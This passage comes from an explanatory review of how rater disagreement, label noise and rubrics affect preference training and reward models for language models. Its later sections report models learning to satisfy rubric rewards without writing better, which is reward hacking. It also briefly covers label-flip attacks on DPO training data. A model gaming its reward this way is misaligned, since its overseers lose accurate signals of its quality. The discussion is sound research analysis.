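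Raters could also exploit the Borda count. If the 60% who prefer A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win. Just over a fifth of all raters doing this would be enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out the incentive but don't show that raters act on it. To do so, a rater would need some idea of how the others were voting.

### What comparisons leave out

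Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, which criterion they applied, and ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency can be harmless. If each response's value to a rater varies randomly around its average, independently and by similar amounts for every response, the reward model still ranks responses by their average value. A liking for long answers breaks this condition because it raises the value of all long answers together.

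In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The information is extremely valuable to a minority. Comparisons record which response each student prefers but not how strongly, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often.

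Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank responses by their average value to raters if the comparisons don't show who made them, even with unlimited data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related result for DPO, that choices between two responses aren't enough to separate groups with different preferences. One proposed remedy is to have raters compare three responses at a time.

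Recording which labels came from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues partly corrected DPO by pairing each label with another from the same user. They could learn the best policy for the average user if every type of user labeled every pair, but their method used only the pairs on which all types agreed. They proved that no method that trains the policy directly on labels, as DPO does, can learn that best policy and also use the remaining pairs. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids this problem but takes more resources.

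Finding out whether such groups exist is also difficult. Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles in the designers' majority votes, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random voting would produce a cycle on 21.1% of prompts. The rate was lower on all nine criteria, significantly so on four, and the researchers concluded that the designers didn't belong to factions with different tastes. But when five raters split into two factions with fixed rankings, the majority always follows the larger faction, so no cycle can occur. The test therefore misses such splits, though it can detect some splits among three or more factions.

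### Correcting for flipped labels

When disagreement really does come from random mistakes, developers can correct for it during training. Chowdhury and colleagues' method, robust DPO, replaces the usual loss with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the share of labels that are flipped. The same formula works for reward models. For example, suppose the model puts the better response two points ahead, so the loss is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a flipped one. If 20% of labels are flipped, the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. Their average, weighted 80 to 20, is 0.13, the loss that a correct label would have given.

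Label smoothing, an older method, adds the reversed label's loss instead of subtracting it. This stops the model from becoming too confident in any one label, but it also shrinks the gaps between scores, so it doesn't undo the effect of the flips.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training a small model to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels deliberately flipped. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews an average of 0.88 out of 1 after ordinary DPO and 0.99 after robust DPO, the same as with clean labels. With a separate reward model, the correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94.

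A later test was less favourable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained with some labels flipped against one trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate would mean full recovery. Across flip rates from 10% to 30%, ordinary DPO averaged 40.7%, robust DPO 45.3% and label smoothing 36.8%. Robust DPO recovered about half of the loss, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. Their own method, which weights each label by its estimated reliability, won 53% to 55%. Correcting for the flips alone wouldn't raise the win rate above 50%, so the weighting may also have reduced the effect of mistakes in the original labels.

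### When the errors aren't random

Outside an experiment, nobody knows the true flip rate. A developer might estimate it from disagreement between raters, but that treats every minority opinion as a mistake. The correction in effect changes the share of raters who prefer a response to

corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If 82% of people truly prefer one response and 18% prefer the other, two raters agree about 70% of the time. A developer who assumed one right answer would set the error rate ε at 18%. Correcting for that error would raise the majority's share from 82% to 100% and erase the minority's preference. Repeated ratings by the same people give a better estimate of ε.

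A single flip rate is also unrealistic. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who make more mistakes when two responses have similar scores. The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for mistakes of this kind, so correcting for them again would overstate the preference in close pairs. For example, correcting with ε at 20% turns a 60–40 split into 67–33.

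The same arithmetic makes shared bias worse. If 60% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a correct one, the correction raises the false answer's share to 67%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tries to solve this by estimating a separate flip rate for each example. The method ignores a label when its estimated rate is 50%, and can reverse the label when the rate is higher. This could work if the model has learned from better labels elsewhere. But if all the data has the same bias, the model will have learned it too, and the method will have no basis for estimating a high flip rate for the biased labels.

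Deliberate attacks raise a similar difficulty, because an attacker can choose which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a method that limits the damage by trimming the influence of suspect comparisons. Its guarantees still include one error term for the trimming and another for the flipped labels that get through. Biased raters' errors also favour particular kinds of response, so developers need evidence from outside the votes, such as test pairs with known answers, to identify which labels to reverse.

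## What happens when models are trained on contested preferences

Training on human preferences can improve a model even when many of the labels are wrong, provided the errors are scattered. In one experiment, training still helped after researchers reversed 45% of the labels. Errors concentrated in particular kinds of pairs sometimes did far more harm, even at much lower rates. On matters of taste, where there may be no right label, reward models predict people's choices poorly, but training on their scores can still improve a model's answers.

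### Flipping labels on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much a known share of wrong labels harms training on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in conversation. They treated a large reward model as a perfect rater, had it choose the better response in each pair, and reversed between 5% and 50% of its choices. They then trained a small language model on the resulting labels with DPO, which learns directly from comparisons, and used the large reward model to compare the trained model's responses with those it gave before training.

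When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made the model worse.

The formula for random flips, 1 / (1 − 2ε)², explains why the damage accelerates as the share ε of wrong labels grows:

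| Wrong labels | Signal left in each label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

Gao and colleagues also made errors more likely on close pairs and, separately, added random error to the reward model's scores. At the same overall error rate, all three kinds of error did similar harm. But none favoured a particular kind of response, and there was only one standard of quality to learn, so the experiment covers mistakes and not differences in taste.

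### What accuracy hides

Reward models look more robust than this when judged only by accuracy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of up to seven billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and the researchers concluded that all four datasets tolerate errors very well. Reporting accuracy as a share of the best result makes the models look better than they are, because a reward model that is right 70% of the time would keep 71% of its accuracy if it guessed at random. The lowest result, 78.9% for a model trained on Anthropic's data, could therefore mean an accuracy of only about 55%.

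*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when 25% of the labels were random and to 75.7% when 50% were. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so randomizing 50% of labels is roughly comparable to reversing 25%.

Wu found that swapping 10% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at 16% swapped labels for a small reward model and at 33% for a larger one. A smaller gap does no harm if the reward model still ranks the responses in the same order, so Wu also tested whether the reward models could still pick good responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidates and the reward model chose the one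 it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the choices.

The benefit of choosing among candidate responses shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and it vanished at 50%. Even at 50%, the scores the corrupted model gave its choices kept rising as it got more candidates. They were bound to, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first eight. A developer therefore can't take rising scores as evidence of better responses.

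### Errors with a pattern

Human errors probably aren't random, so *When Human Preferences Flip* reversed labels according to features of the pair, such as response length. It reversed the labels of all pairs past a certain threshold, which concentrated the errors on particular kinds of pair. The researchers then trained a one-billion-parameter model using ordinary DPO. The table gives the model's accuracy on clean test pairs and its LLM-judged win rate against the same model before preference training.

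| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data, flipping 10% of labels barely affected accuracy on test pairs but left the model worse than it was before training. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of labels reduced accuracy nearly to chance but hardly lowered the win rate. Accuracy on test pairs is evidently a poor guide to how well the trained model writes.

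The collapse on HH_Golden may be unusually severe because the dataset's preferred and rejected responses come from distinct sources. This makes them easy to tell apart, which the researchers think encourages overfitting.

### Reward models and creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test reward models on taste. The benchmark contains 1,800 pairs of responses to writing requests, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the responses, in 51 categories ranging from poems to product manuals. The researchers removed responses with obvious errors, and raters with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair was included only if at least two of three raters favoured the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the responses were similar in length.

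The researchers discarded pairs without this agreement, so the benchmark tests whether a model recognises shared taste and doesn't test how it handles contested taste. But the two-out-of-three rule is weaker than it sounds. If raters scored at random, about 63% of pairs would pass it, although the other rules would remove some of these.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 46.8% to 62.6% | 51.2% to 55.6% |
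| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, reasons first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, reasons first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reasons first | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Fourteen LLM judges | 46.4% to 68.7% | 42.0% to 62.7% |

The standard reward models averaged 52.7% over both languages, barely better than chance. Of the three reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring, the best reached 81.8% in English. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the best model's success. The abstract nevertheless gives 81.8% as the figure for this type of model when contrasting it with the standard models' average.

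The 52.7% average may also be inaccurate, because two of the four standard models have the same English results in seven of eight genres and the same English average, 46.8%. This is almost certainly a copying error, so at least one of those English averages is probably wrong. Without both models' English results, the overall average rises to 54.7%. One of the two models, AceMath-7B, was also built to judge mathematics. The researchers describe the standard models as indistinguishable from chance, but the best one scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, where guessing would rarely exceed 53%.

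The paired responses can't have been matched very closely in length either. The lengths of the preferred English responses varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones, which would be impossible if the two responses in every pair were about equally long.

Later LLM judges haven't done much better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on 526 of the pairs. GPT-5.2 matched the raters' preference 53% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58%, and Qwen3-32B 64% when it reasoned first.

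### Everyday questions

Reward models that differ widely on correctness perform much more alike on everyday requests. For *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 10,794 votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They chose creative and practical requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy, sorted them into 87 topics, and took six from each for a benchmark called DailyBench. They also held back some of the votes to test seven reward models.

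The seven models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness, but their averages on the held-back votes all fell between 60% and 69%. The best model on RewardBench 2 averaged 68.7% on the votes, and the worst averaged 62.3%. The scores aren't directly comparable, because RewardBench 2 mostly involves picking the best of four responses, while the votes compare two. But the spread shrank from 25 points to nine, so being good at spotting errors gave a model only a modest advantage on the votes.

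Many of the votes were between two good answers. Two other raters checked 50 of the pairs and found both responses acceptable more than 92% of the time. GPT-4o suggested the same kinds of reasons for preferring the winning responses as for preferring the losing ones. For example, some users wanted detail and others wanted brevity.

A perfect reward model couldn't match all these votes, because each came from a single user and users disagree. If two users would agree 65% of the time, its maximum accuracy would range from 65%, if disagreement is confined to pairs that split users 50/50, to 77%, if it is spread evenly across all pairs. The best models may therefore already be close to the limit.

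### A weak signal can still train a model

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model in Jia and colleagues' test, worked well in training despite its accuracy of only 69%. *Where and What to Reward?* used it to train a language model with four billion parameters, and compared this with training on rewards from programs that check the final answer, using 5,000 prompts each time. The table gives the trained models' win rates on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, with an LLM as judge.

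| Training prompts | Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | answer checker | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many fields | answer checker | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics | reward model | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many fields | reward model | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | reward model | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat | reward model | 61.2% | 79.4% |

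With the reward model, results improved steadily as the prompts became more open-ended. Adding more checkable data did not have the same effect. A model that another team trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts reached only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. The gap on Arena-Hard was still 77.0% to 62.8% after adjusting for length and formatting, so longer answers don't explain it.

Reinforcement learning can use a weak signal because it adjusts the model over thousands of responses. Errors in different directions largely cancel out, while a consistent preference for clearer or more complete answers adds up, and so does any shared bias.

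So preferences on open-ended tasks contain useful information that an answer checker can't supply, but it is less certain that this information came from the contested comparisons. The untrained model won only 4.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, so it could improve a lot in ways that nearly everyone would welcome. The reward model's developers had also cleaned their preference data repeatedly before training on it. Gains may be smaller for a model that already writes well and has mostly matters of taste left to learn.

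### Filtering, correcting and weighting labels

Filtering preference data has improved trained models, though mostly in simulations. Gao and colleagues got better results for some kinds of error by dropping pairs on which a model had low confidence. Keeping the trained model closer to its starting point, another common remedy, generally didn't help. *Users as Annotators* (2025) filtered the labels of 400 simulated users before DPO, which improved results substantially in most settings and marginally in another.

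Some researchers reverse suspect labels instead of dropping them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reported that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse, and that flipping their labels made it better. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 20% to 25% of human labels that a model disagreed with, and DPO on the revised labels produced a higher win rate than DPO on the originals.

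Wu's results seem to conflict with this, because swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal. One possible reason is that *RLTHF* flipped only labels that differed from the model's, while Wu swapped close pairs in general. Flipping is risky when the disagreement is about taste, because it replaces a person's preference with the model's label.

The method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, which estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, also improved trained models. With 40% of labels flipped, it raised the win rate of an eight-billion-parameter model from 56.1% to 68.5%. But the researchers had generated the flips with the same type of formula that the method uses to detect them. On the original UltraFeedback labels, the method raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but did not improve its win rate.

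The evidence is better for weighting raters by their estimated reliability, because one test used real disagreement. *RE-PO* (2025) applied this approach to MultiPref, which has 227 raters. It raised one model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%, and another's from 28.8% to 31.8%.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar procedure in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. It estimates the right answer for each pair from the votes, scores each rater by how often they agreed with these estimates, and estimates the answers again with more weight on the higher-scoring raters. These steps repeat until the estimates settle. Pairs on which reliable raters disagree then count for less in training. With five equally reliable raters and a typical setting of the formula, a unanimous pair might get a weight of 0.98,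 a 4–1 vote 0.75 and a 3–2 vote 0.53. Huang and colleagues report that this method produces better models than standard methods do.

Both procedures assume that each pair has one underlying answer, so a careful rater with unusual tastes will look unreliable and lose influence. A benchmark that measures general approval won't reveal this loss, and a model may even score higher because of it.

### Keeping every rating

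*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of handling disagreement in the same data. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 responses on a five-point scale, with about three ratings per response. Raters gave different scores about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

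| Treatment of the ratings | Ratings kept | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | about three per response | −0.242 |
| Average them | one per response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | at most one per response | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's score | one per response | −0.146 |
| Keep only full agreement | one for about 15% of responses | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information and that discarding it weakens training. Keeping only the responses that all raters agreed on did badly, but it also removed most of the data. The fairest comparison is between averaging and using one rater's score, because both keep one rating for every response. Averaging did much better, and almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed. Most of the benefit may come from using more people's opinions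 rather than from preserving their differences. Lower toxicity is also a narrow measure of success, and an LLM judge scored it.

### Predicting or personalising preferences

There is less evidence for methods that try to reproduce disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' distributional reward models became better at spotting disputed pairs, but that result concerns the reward model rather than a language model's answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) aims to make a language model's answers follow the spread of human opinion, and notes that few papers have attempted this. If people split 60 to 40 on a question, such a model would give the two answers in about the same proportion. A win rate is a poor test of this because it rewards the more popular answer.

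Personalising has also worked mainly in reward models. Jia and colleagues trained a reward model to take a stated criterion into account, such as a preference for short answers, and it picked the intended response 97.3% of the time. This was much easier than predicting votes, because GPT-4o had read both responses and written each criterion as a reason to prefer one of them. The researchers used the reward model to rank existing language models for different users, not to train a new language model.

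Ali and colleagues trained separate language models on ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings made answers slightly less toxic than training on men's, by 0.035 on the table's scale. Members of the same group still disagreed considerably, with an alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model trained for a group would not fully suit many of its members. The researchers scored these models with an LLM judge and didn't test whether people preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings.

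## Replacing one overall judgment with a list of specific criteria

Raters agree much more when they answer a list of specific questions than when they give one overall verdict, as long as the questions have factual answers. Such a list, called a rubric, is the most common remedy for disagreement on open-ended tasks. But someone still has to choose the questions and weight them, and people can disagree about that too.

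### Scoring a report item by item

Suppose two raters judge a report on whether a city should make its buses free. The rubric has three criteria, and each rater weights them by importance.

| Criterion | Met? | First rater's weight | Second rater's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | yes | 5 | 3 |
| Gives a source for every cost estimate | no | 3 | 5 |
| Discusses the effect on car traffic | yes | 2 | 2 |

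The usual score is the weight of the criteria that the report meets, divided by the total weight:

score = (w1 × c1 + w2 × c2 + w3 × c3) / (w1 + w2 + w3)

Each w is a weight, and each c is 1 if the report meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The report scores 0.7 with the first rater's weights and 0.5 with the second's. Another report that gives its sources and discusses traffic but makes no recommendation scores 0.5 with the first rater's weights and 0.7 with the second's. The raters agree on all six yes-or-no answers but prefer different reports.

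If a developer fixes the weights in advance, both raters will produce the same scores, even though neither has changed their mind about how much each criterion matters. The experts who judged research reports for Hwang and colleagues seemed to differ over how to weight the criteria.

### How much agreement improves

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared the two ways of judging on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers, each around 200 words long. Three raters scored each whole summary for faithfulness to its source. Three raters also marked every clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the marks. The table gives the standard deviation between raters on a 100-point scale.

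| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order. Marking every clause is slow, but marking a random half gave almost the same ranking of the summaries as marking them all (Kendall's tau of 0.89).

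Some of the improvement is arithmetic, because an average of many small judgments varies less than one large judgment. If raters marked each of 20 clauses at random, with an 80% chance of calling it faithful, their scores would have a standard deviation of about nine points, even though they would agree on which clauses were wrong only by chance. So the clause-by-clause scores are steadier, which is useful, but the table doesn't show that raters found the same errors. For the stories, the comparison is also between different groups of raters, because the whole-summary scores came from an earlier project that had hired its own.

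Agreement was almost perfect in a much newer study, *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that involve reading blueprints, charts, scans and maps. The tasks have an average of 71 yes-or-no criteria each, weighted from 1 to 5. For each of 50 tasks, three experts independently graded the same piece of work by an AI model. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of the criteria, and kappa was 0.996. The work failed about 30% of the criteria by weight, so the experts didn't agree just because nearly every criterion was an easy pass.

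The experts graded only criteria with weights of 3 or more, though, which make up about half of the benchmark, because the researchers wanted to concentrate on factual, quantitative and structural requirements. The researchers also removed some redundant checks that good work had passed. The remaining criteria state the expected value and how far an answer may differ from it, and Singh and colleagues say that near-unanimity is to be expected on such objective checks. The 99.8% is therefore not comparable with the 71% agreement on overall preferences in GDPval.

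An automated grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of the same criteria. It was more often too lenient than too strict, passing 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed and failing 2.1% of those they had passed.

RubricsTree (Zhang, Li and colleagues at Google Research, 2026), developed for grading AI health advice, also improved agreement between an automated grader and experts. It has more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, and a language model selects the ones relevant to each question. The grader's ICC with a panel of six experts was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for an earlier grader that applied broad principles. Kappa rose from 0.431 to 0.787. These figures don't measure how closely the six experts agreed with one another, so they don't show that the criteria made people more consistent.

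Agreement also depended on the kind of question. Kappa was 1.000 on questions about users' own health data, where the grader can compare an answer with recorded numbers. It was 0.657 on requests for explanations, more than double the earlier grader's 0.304.

### Criteria that still need judgment

Specific criteria help less when each one calls for judgment. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health answers had a written description for every score and still disagreed. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), two university instructors independently graded each of 55 student research proposals on 36 criteria, most of them worth one or two points. The instructors had discussed difficult cases in calibration sessions or watched a recording of one, but their agreement was still low, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.20.

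| Group of criteria | Raw agreement, with partial credit for near misses | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Form and structure | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Schedule | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Metadata | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Approach | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Motivation | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Methodology | 0.62 | 0.18 |

Zyska and colleagues conclude that instructors agreed least about content (motivation, approach and methodology). That is true of raw agreement, but alpha was even lower for language and metadata. The researchers are probably right to rely on raw agreement here, because more than 90% of the proposals received the same score on several criteria, which makes alpha unreliable. Agreement on methodology was low by both measures.

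Instructors can find the same fault in a proposal and still score it differently. In one case, two instructors both thought a proposal didn't state a clear research question, but one gave it 1 point out of 2 on that criterion and the other gave it 0.

Better wording would resolve some disagreements between raters. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes a criterion that a guide cane for blind people "must have sections that are a white color". One rater thought this required at least two white sections, but the criterion's author had meant any white section. Agreement on this criterion was 0.88, compared with only 0.58 on whether a Kasavu saree, a traditional garment from Kerala, was free of "heavy" embellishment. Defining "heavy" more exactly, for instance by specifying how much of the cloth may be decorated, would increase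 agreement, but raters would then be measuring the area of the decoration instead of judging whether it looked right.

Disagreements about individual criteria may partly cancel out in the total score. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that human raters' agreement on students' answers was well below an alpha of 0.5 for several criteria, while their agreement on the total score was stable across tasks. A stable total may be enough to rank students, but it is less useful to a student who wants to know what to improve or a developer who wants to reward one particular quality.

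### Errors that no criterion covers

Graders who follow a rubric penalise only the faults that its author thought to include. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how much this matters in medicine. OpenAI's o3 model answered questions from three medical benchmarks. Another model then inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies, missed contraindications and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. An LLM judge scored the original and altered answers separately, using the benchmark's own rubric.

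Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, checked 117 pairs sampled from HealthBench, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Much of their disagreement concerned errors such as overconfidence, which may mislead a patient without changing the treatment.

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie, meaning that the inserted error did not change the answer's score. The researchers summarised the results as the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher, plus half the share that tied. Guessing would give 0.5. HealthBench's rubrics gave 0.599, about what you would get if 60% of pairs were tied, the original won 30% and the altered answer won 10%. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question to HealthBench's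 11, scored close to 0.5.

The original answer won most of the pairs for only three of the 13 error types. The reviewers all agreed that some errors mattered, such as wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, but these were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often. An answer that recommends the right drug at a hundred times the correct dose still meets a criterion that covers only the choice of drug. Two other LLM judges produced similar results, so the problem isn't mainly due to one judge.

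Detailed rubrics work mainly because of the criteria that check specific facts. In a separate test on questions with known answers, Farrow and colleagues started with very detailed rubrics and removed every criterion that a grader could settle by looking something up. On the hardest errors, the same measure fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39% of pairs.

These errors were planted, and they may be easier or harder to catch than the ones models make on their own. Nobody checked whether the original answers already contained errors. It may be reasonable for one mistake in a long answer to lower the score by only a few points, but a dangerous dose should lower it at least somewhat.

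The researchers tried two fixes. The first was to add a criterion for each type of error. The judge then caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the treatment errors, but the new criteria specified exactly what to look for. It also flagged real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended. The second fix was to check each claim with a web search, which caught about 78% of the inserted errors in 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. This also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and it's unclear how many of those claims were actually wrong.

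### Rubric scores as training rewards

An LLM judge can apply a rubric to thousands of responses, so developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each question, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric of seven or eight criteria on average. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The model in training then wrote 16 answers to each question, and an LLM judge scored them.

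The researchers tried two ways of scoring. In one, the judge checked each criterion separately and a program computed the weighted average, as in the bus example. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, so the most successful version still relied on one judgment of the whole answer, made after reading the rubric.

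The table gives HealthBench scores for a seven-billion-parameter model after training on different rewards. All the rubric rewards in the table use the single score.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
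| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain score by 12 points, but nearly eight of those points came from showing the judge a reference answer, so the rubric itself added about four. Weighting the criteria by importance seemed to make little difference. In a separate comparison, the trained model scored 37.2% with the importance labels and 38.8% without them.

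A rubric written from a reference answer also repeats any mistakes in that answer. For a question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, one rubric made it essential to recommend about 150 mEq (milliequivalents) of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, because the reference answer included that dose. If the dose were wrong, training with this rubric would reward the model for recommending it.

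These gains may be less general than they look, because HealthBench scores are themselves rubric scores and the main experiments used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in both training and testing. A trained model could therefore do well by learning to satisfy checklists, or that particular judge. Gunjal and colleagues also tested their science model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The improvement over the plain score was up to 7% there, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Any error that a rubric misses in testing is also not penalized in training. Farrow and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on rubric rewards become more complete but less accurate.

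Some developers reward only what a program can check. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a reward for open-ended requests that needs no judge during training. Half of it measures whether a response contains keywords from a reference answer in the same order. The other half runs small programs that check features such as length and formatting. A response could put all the right keywords into false sentences and still score well. Even so, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 39.8 on five benchmarks, compared with 37.2 for one trained on checklist rubrics. As one would expect from a reward based on checkable features, the lead was larger on the two tests of following precise instructions (about four or five points) than on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use general preferences (about two points).

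Developers can combine different kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining answer checks for closed questions with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

### When the score rises and the writing doesn't

A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without writing any better. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write short stories, using a fixed rubric as the reward. The reward climbed steadily almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-5.2, levelled off early. The researchers also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after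 about 100 training steps and then declined.

One solution is to change the criteria during training, starting with one and adding another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the older ones share the rest. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs on each criterion, and a story's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. The resulting model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, while the one trained on a fixed rubric beat it in 57.5%.

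Three professional raters also compared its stories with the original model's and preferred the new ones 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, so two raters agreed about 81% of the time on average. The students who compared stories by much stronger models agreed only 52% of the time. The professionals may have agreed more because training improved a small model's stories so much that the choice was often easy.

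Human raters compared the new stories only with the original model's, so the evidence that changing the criteria works better than a fixed rubric comes from LLM judges. Those judges' rubric scores didn't always match their preferences. On one benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus scored the new stories slightly lower than the original model's (40.0 against 40.8 out of 100) but preferred the new ones in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

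The method also improved the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Comparing answers in pairs added little there. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, are easier to score one answer at a time than criteria such as whether a story has a clear plot.

### Who decides what counts

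When graders use a rubric, people still make the difficult judgments, but they make most of them before grading begins. In the MKA benchmark, an expert spent three to eight hours on each task, assembling the files, solving the problem and writing the criteria, and a second expert reviewed the result. These experts had decided what good work contains and how many points each part is worth before the three graders started.

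Giving every item the same weight is also a decision. In Krishna and colleagues' study, a summary that named the wrong murderer would lose no more points than one that got the colour of a coat wrong. RubricsTree avoids setting weights by hand. It divides the total weight equally among the main branches of its list, then splits each branch's share equally among its items. If one branch had 50 criteria and another had five, each criterion in the smaller branch would count ten times as much. The weight of a safety check could therefore depend on how many other checks the experts put in the same branch.

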